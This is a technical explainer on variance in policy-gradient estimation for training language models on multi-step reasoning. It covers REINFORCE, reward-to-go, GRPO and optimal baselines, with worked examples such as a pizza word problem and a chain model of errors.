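# Reward-to-go estimators, baselines and per-step rewards in multi-step reasoning

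## Reasoning as a chain of decisions, and how a policy gradient is estimated

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a grader gives the result a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it to improve how large language models work through mathematics, programming and other tasks with many steps. The reward usually depends only on the end result, so a model may produce thousands of words of working and the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. The alternative is to reward correct steps along the way. Whether that speeds up learning is largely a statistical matter, because the training procedure has to use random samples to estimate the policy gradient, which is the direction in which to change the model.

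### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler draws one. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, describe this process in reinforcement learning terms. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta$ maps a state to probabilities over actions, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. Since an action only appends a token to the text, the current state and action determine the next state. A trajectory is one complete sampled attempt, from the prompt to the final answer.

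This description must be extended slightly for agents, which run code or browse the web between stretches of writing. In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) treat the model as the policy in a process whose state changes each turn, partly because of things the model does not control.

Whoever sets up the training decides what counts as a step. Zhang (2026) distinguishes tokens, segments, turns and whole episodes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for dividing credit among actions. In *Attention as a Compass* (2025), a step is a sentence or a paragraph. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models*, group a fixed number of consecutive tokens into one action, arguing that a single decision, such as defining a variable, often takes several tokens to write. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026),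 in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, split the text at turn boundaries or into chunks of equal length.

The choice of what counts as a step greatly changes the number of steps. Zhang puts a solution to an easy school problem at about 500 tokens, a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 or more, and an agent's task at 10 to over 100 turns, which can add up to several hundred thousand tokens. The algebra stays the same because the log-probability of a segment is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a formula for tokens can be converted to one for segments by adding these terms.

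### One problem, scored two ways

In a problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Albert buys two large pizzas of 16 slices each and two small ones of 8 slices each, and eats everything. How many slices does he eat? The solution takes three steps, and the answer is 48. The table shows three invented attempts.

| Attempt | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Terminal reward | Per-step rewards |
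|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 16 = 32 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 32 + 16 = 48 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 2 × 16 = 32 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 32 + 16 = 46 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| C | 2 × 16 = 30 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 30 + 16 = 46 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A terminal reward is given only at the end, here 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so it is the same for attempts B and C. Per-step rewards can distinguish them, but require a rule for which steps earn a reward. The last column uses the rule from *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), under which a step earns 1 only if that step and every earlier one are correct. A grader that looked at each line by itself would give attempt C 0, 1, 1, since its second and third lines are sound arithmetic given what precedes them. In practice the grader is often a process reward model, a trained model that scores individual steps and makes errors. *H1* uses the pizza problem to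 illustrate how such solutions break into parts, but acknowledges that the definition of a step is "currently vague".

### The objective and the REINFORCE estimator

Write $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$. The objective is its expected value when the current policy does the sampling:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)].$$

With a terminal reward of 0 or 1, $J$ is the probability of a correct answer. Training increases $J$ by estimating its gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the list of derivatives with respect to each parameter, and moving the parameters a small step along it. Computing the gradient exactly would require a sum over every text the model could write, so training estimates it from a sample of trajectories.

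The basic estimator is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Its building block is the score, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$: the direction in parameter space that makes the action just taken more likely. The estimate from one trajectory is the total reward times the summed scores,

$$\hat g = R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

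If the attempt's reward is high, the update makes all of the attempt's actions more likely, and if the reward is zero, the update is zero. Williams already covered the case of a single reward at the end of an episode, which is now standard for language models.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many trajectories is the true gradient. The proof takes three lines. Let $p_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory. Then

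$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$$

$$= \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The second line uses $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. The third uses the fact that $\log p_\theta(\tau)$ is a sum of log-probabilities, one per action, plus terms for the prompt and the environment that do not depend on $\theta$. Those terms have zero gradient, so the same estimator works for agents even when their environment is random.

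The argument assumes that the samples come from the policy under training. Han and Hu point out that large training systems routinely break this assumption because they generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. Reweighting the samples corrects for the mismatch but adds some noise.

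Suppose a single step succeeds with probability $q$, and $q$ itself is the parameter. The score is $1/q$ after a success and $-1/(1-q)$ after a failure. At $q = 0.8$ these are 1.25 and −5, and their average is $0.8 \times 1.25 - 0.2 \times 5 = 0$. Scores average to zero under any policy because probabilities sum to one, so raising one action's probability lowers others. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the REINFORCE estimate is 1.25 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1, which is the correct derivative because $J = q$ here.

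No individual sample returned 1, however. An unbiased estimator is correct on average, and its variance measures how far individual samples typically fall from that average. Averaging $N$ independent trajectories divides the variance by $N$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many trajectories. The batch size needed depends on the noise relative to the signal. A variance of 0.15, or a standard deviation of about 0.39, is small relative to a true gradient of 10 but large relative to one of 0.01.

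### A chain with no recovery

To see how this plays out over many steps it helps to have a model simple enough to solve. Motwani and colleagues supply one. A task has $H$ steps. Step $k$ succeeds with probability $q_k$, provided that all earlier steps succeeded. One error spoils everything after it. Seen from step $k$, the chain then has three parts:

- the reach probability $s = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_{k-1}$, the chance that every earlier step was correct;
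- $q_k$, the chance that step $k$ itself succeeds once reached;
- $T = q_{k+1} \cdots q_H$, the chance that all later steps succeed, given that step $k$ did.

The whole trajectory succeeds with probability $P = s\,q_k\,T$. If every $q_k$ is 0.8, a 10-step chain succeeds with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 10.7%. A 50-step chain succeeds with probability $0.8^{50}$, or about 0.0014%, which is about one in 70,000 attempts.

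The chain simplifies real reasoning in three ways. It gives every step the same probability of success, which probably overestimates how well real models do. Motwani and colleagues measured a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, at 82.8% on single GSM8K problems, and then fed the answer of one problem into the next. Accuracy on these linked pairs was 35.1%, compared with the 68.5% expected if each problem had stayed as easy as before. The chain also rules out recovery, which underestimates models that can notice a mistake and go back. Fu and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that a line of reasoning never loses ground because the model can always return to an earlier result. Finally, every step in the chain can lose the reward, whereas Pernot and Retault argue that agents spend most of their turns on routine actions that hardly affect the outcome. The chain is therefore a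 good description of a long calculation whose steps depend on each other, but a poorer one of an agent organizing files.

### Value, advantage and sample complexity

The value function $V(s_t)$ is the expected reward-to-go from a state under the current policy, the reward-to-go being the sum of rewards from that step to the end. Let $Q(s_t, a_t)$ be the same expectation once the policy has also taken action $a_t$. The advantage is the difference,

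$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

In the chain with a terminal reward, a trajectory that reaches step $k$ without error has value $q_k T$, where $q_k$ is the probability of getting step $k$ right and $T$ is the probability of getting all later steps right. A correct step raises the value to $T$, an advantage of $(1-q_k)T$, and an error drops it to zero, an advantage of $-q_k T$. With 10 steps and $q = 0.8$, these advantages are +0.027 and −0.107 at the first step, and +0.2 and −0.8 at the last. Both steps must be correct to earn the reward, but a correct first step raises the expected reward far less because any of the nine later steps can still go wrong.

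These quantities are rarely known during training. The popular shortcut is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each by its reward minus the group's mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. With a terminal reward, every token in an answer receives the same score. Researchers also call this score an advantage, although it describes the whole trajectory rather than any single action. The group's mean serves as a baseline, a number subtracted from the reward to reduce noise.

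Sample complexity is the number of trajectories that training needs to reach a stated level of performance. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) counts it as trajectories per update times the number of updates. A noisy gradient can increase either factor, since training may need larger batches or many small steps that partly undo each other.

### What a rare reward costs

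Now apply REINFORCE to the chain with a terminal reward, and look at the derivative with respect to a single $q_k$. The estimate is $1/q_k$ when the whole trajectory succeeds and 0 when it does not. Its mean is $P/q_k$, and its variance divided by its squared mean comes out as

$$\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

This is also the number of trajectories at which the noise in the average is as large as the signal. It is about 8 for 10 steps and about 70,000 for 50 steps. With 50 steps, reducing the noise to a tenth of the signal would take 7 million trajectories. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that, for any 0/1 reward, the mean of such an estimate in any direction is at most $\sqrt{P}$ times its root-mean-square size, so the ratio is always at least $(1-P)/P$. The chain meets this bound exactly, so these figures are the best case for plain REINFORCE.

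GRPO has the same problem, more visibly. When all answers in a group earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, and the group yields no learning signal, as Xu and Ding (2025) stress in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. Nearly every group of that size contains at least one success on the 10-step chain, but only about one in 1,100 does on the 50-step chain, and the rest provide no signal.

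Real training sets contain many problems like this. In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave two small mathematics models 50 attempts at each of 1,000 training problems. One model never solved 34% of them, and the other never solved 25.8%. (Since September 2025, the preprint has carried a notice that its authors are investigating an issue and that results may change.) Fu and colleagues report a simulated long task in which the first success took over 12 million samples.

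Per-step rewards make some reward common on a long chain, where a terminal reward is rare. Under the rule that gives 1 for each step up to the first error, an average attempt at the 50-step chain receives about 4.0, against 0.000014 under the terminal reward. Almost every attempt now provides some information, but nearly all of it concerns the early steps. Per-step rewards don't make the late steps any easier to reach. The policy still reaches step 50 without an error only once in 56,000 attempts, and the reward at step 50 provides no information on the other attempts. This leaves open when per-step rewards reduce the number of trajectories that training needs, and by how much.

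## Reward-to-go: leaving out rewards an action cannot affect

REINFORCE multiplies the score of every action by the total reward of the trajectory. With per-step rewards, that total includes rewards the model earned before it took the action. Attempt B at the pizza problem earned per-step rewards of 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 2, so REINFORCE makes all three steps more likely, including the mistaken 32 + 16 = 46. The estimate is still correct on average, because attempts that add correctly earn a total of 3 and produce larger updates toward the correct sum. But training needs many samples before these opposing updates average out to a clear direction.

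The reward-to-go estimator multiplies each step's score by the total reward from that step onward. For attempt B the multipliers become 2, 1 and 0, so the mistaken sum gets no reinforcement.

### Why the past drops out

Write $z_t$ for the score of the action at step $t$ and $r_k$ for the reward at step $k$, in a trajectory of $H$ steps. Split the total reward into the part collected before step $t$ and the reward-to-go:

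$$R = C_t + G_t, \qquad C_t = \sum_{k<t} r_k, \qquad G_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k.$$

Now fix the history $h_t$, meaning everything up to and including the state $s_t$ but not the action $a_t$. Given this history, $C_t$ is a known number and can come out of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[z_t C_t \mid h_t] = C_t \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = C_t\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = C_t\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

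The result is zero for every history, so it is also zero on average over histories. Dropping the past leaves the estimator

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{H} z_t\, G_t,$$

which has the same mean as REINFORCE.

Textbooks often justify this step by "causality", meaning that an action cannot influence rewards that came before it. Siboni (2026), in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations*, objects that this explanation obscures where the terms vanish. The terms with past rewards vanish because the score averages to zero once the history is fixed. This argument fails for future rewards because they can depend on the action, so dropping them would generally bias the gradient.

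The proof also assumes that each reward depends only on what happened up to its own step. A grader that reads a complete solution before marking its steps can violate this assumption. If a later line changes the mark on line 1, the action that produced the later line affected that reward, so leaving the reward out of that action's reward-to-go biases the estimate.

Reward-to-go can greatly reduce the noise on the chain from the previous section. Suppose an attempt reaches the last of three steps without an error, and this step succeeds with probability 0.8, so its score is again 1.25 for success or −5 for failure. The full return is then 3 or 2, which gives estimates of 3.75 or −10. The reward-to-go is 1 or 0, which gives estimates of 1.25 or 0. Both estimators average 1, but the variance is 30.25 with the full return and 0.25 with reward-to-go. At the last step of a 50-step chain, the full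 return gives estimates of 62.5 or −245, and their variance is about 15,000. The variance with reward-to-go is still 0.25.

### Where the estimator comes from

Researchers usually credit reward-to-go to Williams, whose 1992 paper only sketches it. Williams notes that when there are rewards at every step, one could simply use their sum, but that there is "a potentially better way" if each reward depends only on earlier inputs and outputs. He suggests treating an episode of $k$ steps as $k$ overlapping learning problems that all start at the beginning of the episode.

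Siboni's derivation in effect fills them in. The expected total reward is a sum of expected rewards, one per step, and the reward at step $k$ depends only on the first $k$ actions. Applying REINFORCE to each reward separately gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\Big[r_k \sum_{t \le k} z_t\Big].$$

The terms that contain a given $z_t$ involve exactly the rewards from step $t$ onward, so there are no past rewards to cancel.

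Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, reached the same result from the value side. Their policy gradient theorem, for a task with a fixed starting state and no discounting, reads

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a),$$

where $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$. For a language model, whose state contains all the text so far, that is the probability of producing this text. Since $Q$ is the expected reward-to-go after an action, the past is absent from the start. Training does not know $Q$, but the rewards that actually follow the action are an unbiased sample of it. Substituting them gives the reward-to-go estimator, which Sutton and colleagues identify with Williams's algorithm.

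### A terminal reward leaves nothing to drop

With a terminal reward, every $r_k$ before the last is zero, so $C_t = 0$ and $G_t = R$ at every step. The two estimators therefore agree on every sample, not just on average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) calls the absence of intermediate rewards the "Zero-Reward Assumption" and identifies it as the basis of GRPO and the related methods ReMax and RLOO. The plain policy gradient is the same whether one treats a response as a single action or as many.

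Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, dated 19 May, explains that with a terminal reward, it makes no difference whether a response is treated as one action or as many. With per-token rewards, the multi-step version should have lower variance because it leaves out past rewards. This corrects a claim that Jang, a former robotics researcher at Google DeepMind, made that month in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding the Go program AlphaGo. He had suggested that the reason developers treat a whole response as one action is that splitting it into many introduces correlations that magnify the variance. He now attributes the practice to the difficulty of obtaining good per-token rewards. For example, whether code passes its tests is a property of the whole program.

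The erratum keeps one part of the original argument. The variance of a sum includes a covariance for every pair of terms:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(R\sum_{t=1}^{H} z_t\Big) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathrm{Var}(R z_t) + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(R z_i, R z_j).$$

There are $H$ variances and $H(H-1)/2$ covariances, so a response of $H$ = 10,000 tokens has about 50 million covariances. If the covariances are all positive and of similar size, the variance grows with the square of the length. Jang stresses that this growth depends on the length of the response, however one counts the actions.

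For the usual 0/1 reward, however, the variance grows more slowly than in this worst case. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) shows that the variance is at most $CH$ when the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the mean squared length of each score is at most $C$. A reward in this range cannot make the estimate longer than the sum of the scores. The cross terms in that sum's mean squared length vanish because each score has mean zero given what came before. Quadratic growth therefore requires rewards or scores that get larger as responses get longer. Even when the variance grows linearly, the number of samples needed can grow much faster, because the true gradient can shrink as well, as it does with every added step on the chain with a terminal reward.

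### Independent rewards: about half the noise

When rewards do arrive at every step, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, offer a simple estimate of what reward-to-go saves. Let each reward have variance $\sigma^2$. The full return then has variance $H\sigma^2$, and REINFORCE multiplies every score by it. The reward-to-go at step $t$ contains only $H-t+1$ rewards, so its variance is $(H-t+1)\sigma^2$, which falls in a straight line to $\sigma^2$ at the last step. The average over all steps is

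$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\,\sigma^2 = \frac{H+1}{2}\,\sigma^2.$$

For 50 steps this is $25.5\sigma^2$ instead of $50\sigma^2$, or about half. Variances add this way only if the rewards are uncorrelated, as independent rewards are. Li and colleagues rely on this assumption without stating it.

Their calculation describes only the number that multiplies the score, but the variance of the product affects training. The halving carries over to the gradient in one natural case, when a grader adds random errors to otherwise correct rewards. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives suitable assumptions: the errors have mean zero and equal variance, they are independent of each other, and each error is independent of the states and actions up to its step. Under these assumptions, the reward-to-go estimator stays unbiased, and the paper bounds the variance that the errors add.

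The full-return estimator contains $H^2$ products of a score and an error. If the errors also have no influence on later actions and all scores have the same mean squared length $C$, these products are uncorrelated and each adds $\sigma^2 C$ to the variance. Reward-to-go keeps $H(H+1)/2$ of them, which for 50 steps is 1,275 out of 2,500.

But rewards for correct reasoning are rarely independent. On the chain, a step can earn 1 only if every earlier step did, and reward-to-go cut the variance at the last of three steps by a factor of 121. One half is a reasonable guide to how much grader noise reward-to-go removes, but not to its total effect.

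*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) gives a more general comparison for discounted rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. As the number of steps grows without limit, its upper bound on the variance stays finite for the reward-to-go form but keeps growing for REINFORCE. A lower upper bound does not prove that the variance is lower on any particular task.

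### When dropping the past adds noise

Reward-to-go does not always have lower variance than the full return, although Siboni and Jang both state without conditions that it does. A two-step task provides a counterexample. The first step has no choice of action and always gives a reward of −1. At the second step, the policy picks one of two actions with equal probability. One has score +0.5 and reward 1.1, and the other has score −0.5 and reward 0.9. The true gradient is 0.05.

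| Second action | Score | Full return | Score × full return | Reward-to-go | Score × reward-to-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | +0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Worse | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | −0.45 |

The full return gives the exact gradient, 0.05, on every trajectory, so its variance is 0. Reward-to-go gives 0.55 or −0.45, with a variance of 0.25. Its average over 100 trajectories still has a standard deviation of 0.05, as large as the gradient.

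The first reward contains no information about the second action. Including it lowers the variance here because both options for the second action pay about 1, and the first reward of −1 happens to cancel most of that shared amount, leaving the difference between them. If the first reward is some other constant $c$, the variance with the full return is $(1+c)^2/4$, which is lower than with reward-to-go only when $c$ lies between −2 and 0. At $c = 1$, the variance is 1, four times its value with reward-to-go.

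Given the history, the past rewards sum to a fixed number $C_t$, and the proof above shows that subtracting any such number as a baseline does not change the mean of the gradient estimate. Reward-to-go uses a baseline of 0, and the full return uses a baseline of $-C_t$, since $R = G_t - (-C_t)$. Neither baseline is chosen to reduce variance. Sutton and colleagues noted that adding a function of the state does not change the expected gradient but "can substantially affect the variance".

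When step rewards are 0 or 1, as is common in reasoning tasks, dropping past rewards nonetheless never increases the variance of any single step's term. Neither $C_t$ nor $G_t$ can then be negative, so $(C_t + G_t)^2$ is never smaller than $G_t^2$. The two versions of the term have the same mean, so the one with the smaller mean square has the smaller variance. Where steps share parameters, as they do in a language model, the total variance could still rise or fall because it also depends on covariances between the terms.

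Per-turn penalties are closer to the counterexample. Suppose an agent receives a small penalty each turn and a reward of 1 for finishing the task. Its past rewards are negative, while its expected future reward may be positive. The accumulated penalties can then act as an unintended baseline, and dropping them can make the estimate noisier.

A good baseline prevents this problem. In the two-step task, subtracting 1 from the reward-to-go gives 0.1 or −0.1, so the estimate is always 0.05. Adding the first reward back would raise the variance from 0 to 0.25. More generally, if the baseline minimizes the variance of a step's term for each history, adding past rewards cannot reduce that variance. The guarantee that people attribute to reward-to-go therefore requires a suitable baseline.

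*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward-to-go as a first improvement that leaves the main variance problem unsolved. Successes from easy and difficult states still receive the same weight, even though the policy would probably have succeeded from the easy state anyway. When the only reward comes at the end, reward-to-go changes nothing, so any reduction in noise from adjusting these weights has to come from the baseline.

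## Baselines: what they remove from the noise and what they leave

A baseline is a number that training subtracts from the reward-to-go before multiplying by the score. With a baseline $b_t$ at each step, the estimator becomes

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{H} z_t\,(G_t - b_t).$$

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time. With a baseline of 0.8, a correct answer counts as +0.2 and a wrong one as −0.8. Baselines are used to lower the variance of the gradient estimate without changing its mean. However, they sometimes raise the variance, and they preserve the mean only under a condition that some training systems violate.

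### When a baseline leaves the mean unchanged

The proof in the previous section covered numbers fixed by the history $h_t$. The condition can be looser. A baseline may be random, and may draw on other attempts, as long as it is independent of the action $a_t$ given the history. The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means, so

$$\mathbb{E}[z_t b_t \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[b_t \mid h_t]\;\mathbb{E}[z_t \mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[b_t \mid h_t] \cdot 0 = 0.$$

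A baseline may depend on the prompt, the text so far, or the results of other attempts at the same prompt. It must not depend on anything the action influenced, such as later text in the same response or that response's reward. If the baseline were the response's own reward, every estimate would be zero, which would eliminate the gradient along with the variance.

GRPO breaks the condition mildly, because its group mean includes the response's own reward. Let $m$ be the number of responses in the group and $\bar R_{-i}$ the mean reward of all responses except response $i$. Then

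$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{m-1}{m}\,\big(R_i - \bar R_{-i}\big).$$

The leave-one-out baseline $\bar R_{-i}$ gives an unbiased gradient estimate. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* that using the ordinary group mean instead multiplies the expected gradient by $(m-1)/m$, where $m$ is the group size. This factor is 3/4 for a group of 4 and 63/64 for a group of 64. It is the same for every prompt, so a higher learning rate compensates for it.

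GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which varies between prompts, so no learning rate can compensate for it. With 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is about 0.5 on a prompt the model solves half the time but 0.3 on one it solves 90% of the time, so the division gives the easier prompt extra weight. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) omit the division in *Shrinking the Variance*, citing earlier findings that it biases the objective without improving results.

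### The baseline with the least variance

Fix the history and consider the term for one step, dropping the subscript $t$. The baseline does not affect the term's mean, so minimizing its variance is the same as minimizing its mean square, $\mathbb{E}[z^2(G-b)^2 \mid h]$. The derivative with respect to $b$ is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[z^2(G-b) \mid h]$, and setting it to zero gives

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z^2\, G \mid h]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2 \mid h]}.$$

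With many parameters, $z^2$ is the squared length of the score, and the variance is summed over parameters. The optimal baseline $b^*$ is a weighted average of the reward-to-go. Actions with large scores get more weight because the score multiplies the gap between the reward-to-go and the baseline. Any other baseline $b$ adds $\mathbb{E}[z^2 \mid h]\,(b-b^*)^2$ to the variance.

Williams showed that baselines leave the mean unchanged but gave no rule for choosing one. Weaver and Tao (2001) showed in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the best constant baseline for tasks that go on indefinitely approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In their three-state test problem, the best baseline rose from about 0.6 times the average at a discount factor of 0.4 to almost exactly the average at 0.99. In these tasks, most of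 the rewards that follow an action arrive too late to have anything to do with its score. This reasoning does not apply to a response whose only reward comes at the end.

In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) derived both the formula for baselines that vary with the state and the expression for the added variance. They concluded that the average return is a good constant baseline if the squared score and the return are nearly independent, but can be a poor one otherwise.

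Most training methods instead use the value function, $V = \mathbb{E}[G \mid h]$, which is the formula for $b^*$ without the squared-score weights. The two agree when every action in a state has the same squared score, or when the squared score is unrelated to the reward. Methods use the value function because it only requires predicting rewards, an ordinary regression problem, whereas exact squared scores require a separate backward pass through the network for every token. Zeng and colleagues note that researchers often make this simplification implicitly. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) calls the value baseline a heuristic "with seemingly little formal justification", but accepts that it works well in practice.

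### A step where the value baseline adds noise

The single step from the earlier example succeeds with probability $q = 0.8$, where $q$ is the parameter and success earns 1. The score is 1.25 after a success and −5 after a failure. The true gradient is 1.

| Baseline | Estimate after success (80%) | Estimate after failure (20%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Value, 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 | 2.25 |
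| Optimal, 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The value baseline makes the variance nine times as large as having no baseline at all. A failure is rare, and rare actions have large scores, so its squared score is 25 against 1.5625 for a success. Without a baseline the failure earns 0, and the large score never enters the estimate. With a baseline of 0.8, the failure counts as −0.8, which the score turns into an update of 4. The formula for $b^*$ gives

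$$\frac{0.8 \times 1.5625 \times 1}{0.8 \times 1.5625 + 0.2 \times 25} = 0.2.$$

Weaver and Tao credit the two-action case to Peter Dayan, who found in 1990 that the best baseline weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action. Here that baseline is $1-q$. The variance with any baseline $b$ is $(b-(1-q))^2 / (q(1-q))$, so the value baseline $b=q$ gives lower variance than no baseline only when $q$ is below 2/3. It is optimal at $q = 1/2$. Parameterizing the policy differently, such as by the log-odds of success, multiplies both actions' scores by the same number, so the comparison does not change.

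The value baseline can still have a good record despite this result, because most decisions in a long response are unlike this step. Suppose that before the deciding step the model makes a neutral choice, say between two wordings, also with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and with its own parameter. The choice doesn't affect the reward, so its true gradient is zero and everything it contributes is noise. That noise is $6.25 \times \mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]$, where 6.25 is the mean squared score.

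| Baseline for both steps | Variance at deciding step | Variance at neutral step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 5.00 | 5.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.56 | 2.13 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 3.25 |

For the neutral step, the value is the best baseline because the size of the step's score is unrelated to the reward. A single neutral step makes the value baseline better than none, and with ten, the total noise is 12.25 with the value baseline and 50.25 without a baseline. If most tokens in a response hardly affect the result, the value baseline is a sensible choice overall, even though it adds noise at the few decisions that matter most.

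Baselines also help in ways that variance reduction doesn't explain. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) studies the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales each update according to how strongly the parameters affect the policy. The variance of its gradient estimates is unbounded with or without a value baseline, but training with the baseline still converges to the best policy because the updates are less aggressive. Without a baseline, sampling any action that earns a positive reward makes that action more likely, even if it is a poor one, and repeatedly sampling poor actions can drive the best action's probability toward zero.

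### Noise from the state, the action and the future

In the example with two steps, a baseline of 0.8 still left a variance of 1 at the neutral step, and no other baseline would have done better there. The remaining noise comes from the deciding step, which the model has not yet taken. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, separate such sources with the law of total variance. For the term $z(G-b)$ at one step, with a baseline that depends only on the state, the variance is

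$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[z^2\,\mathrm{Var}(G \mid s,a)\big]}_{\text{future}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}_a\big(z\,(Q-b) \mid s\big)\big]}_{\text{action}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}_a[z\,Q \mid s]\big)}_{\text{state}}.$$

The future part arises because training samples only one continuation after the action, the action part because it samples only one action in each state, and the state part because it samples only some of the states. The baseline $b$ appears only in the action part.

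The 10-step chain with a terminal reward shows how much this limits a baseline. At step $k$, let $s$ again be the probability of reaching the step without an error and $T$ the probability of getting all later steps right. Without a baseline, the state part is $s(1-s)T^2$, the action part is $s(1-q)T^2/q$, and the future part is $sT(1-T)/q$. At $q = 0.8$ they come to:

| Step | State | Action | Future | Total |
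|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.145 | 0.150 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.113 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.150 |

The total variance is the same at every step, but at later steps more of it comes from the state and less from the future. Even the best baseline removes only the action part, which is 3% of the variance at step 1 and 22% at step 10. The value baseline again makes the action part nine times as large, which raises the total variance at step 10 to 0.42.

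Removing the noise from later steps requires an estimate that doesn't depend on how those steps turn out. A critic is a model trained to predict the value of a state. Training can use its prediction after step 1 in place of the eventual reward, and with a perfect critic this reduces the variance at step 1 from 0.150 to 0.005. An imperfect critic introduces bias. The true value after a correct first step is 0.134. If the critic predicts 0.2 there and correctly predicts 0 after an error, the gradient estimate is 49% too large on average, and collecting more samples doesn't correct it. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), a standard compromise, blends estimates that switch to the critic after one step, two steps and so on. A step reward can also replace the final result if it reflects how much the step changed the chance of success. Adding step rewards but still summing all rewards to the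 end leaves the later randomness in the estimate.

Neither a critic nor a baseline reduces the state part of the noise. Only 13% of attempts reach step 10 without an error, and the rest contain no information about that step.

Tucker and colleagues measured the state, action and future parts of the noise on simulated control tasks. In a 100-step task of steering a point mass, the action part was by far the largest without a baseline, and a value-function baseline removed most of it. On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, the future part was the largest once a value baseline was in place, and GAE reduced it. The state part was small, whereas it is larger at the end of the chain, where most attempts have already failed.

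Tucker and colleagues mainly examined methods that let the baseline depend on the action as well as the state, and add a correction term to keep the estimate unbiased. Such a baseline can in principle remove all the variance due to the action, but the learned versions did no better than ordinary state baselines on the tasks they tested. When they read the code behind three of the earlier papers, they found implementation details that introduced bias, and traced the reported gains to those details. Better value predictions would have reduced the variance far more than making the baseline depend on the action.

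### Estimating the value of a prompt

For language models, the most common baselines estimate the probability that the current model answers a given prompt correctly. REINFORCE++ uses the simplest estimate, the mean reward over the whole batch. This baseline is the same for every prompt, so almost all answers to easy prompts score above it and almost all answers to hard prompts score below it. The leave-one-out mean avoids this problem by averaging the rewards of only the other answers to the same prompt, but that leaves few samples to average.

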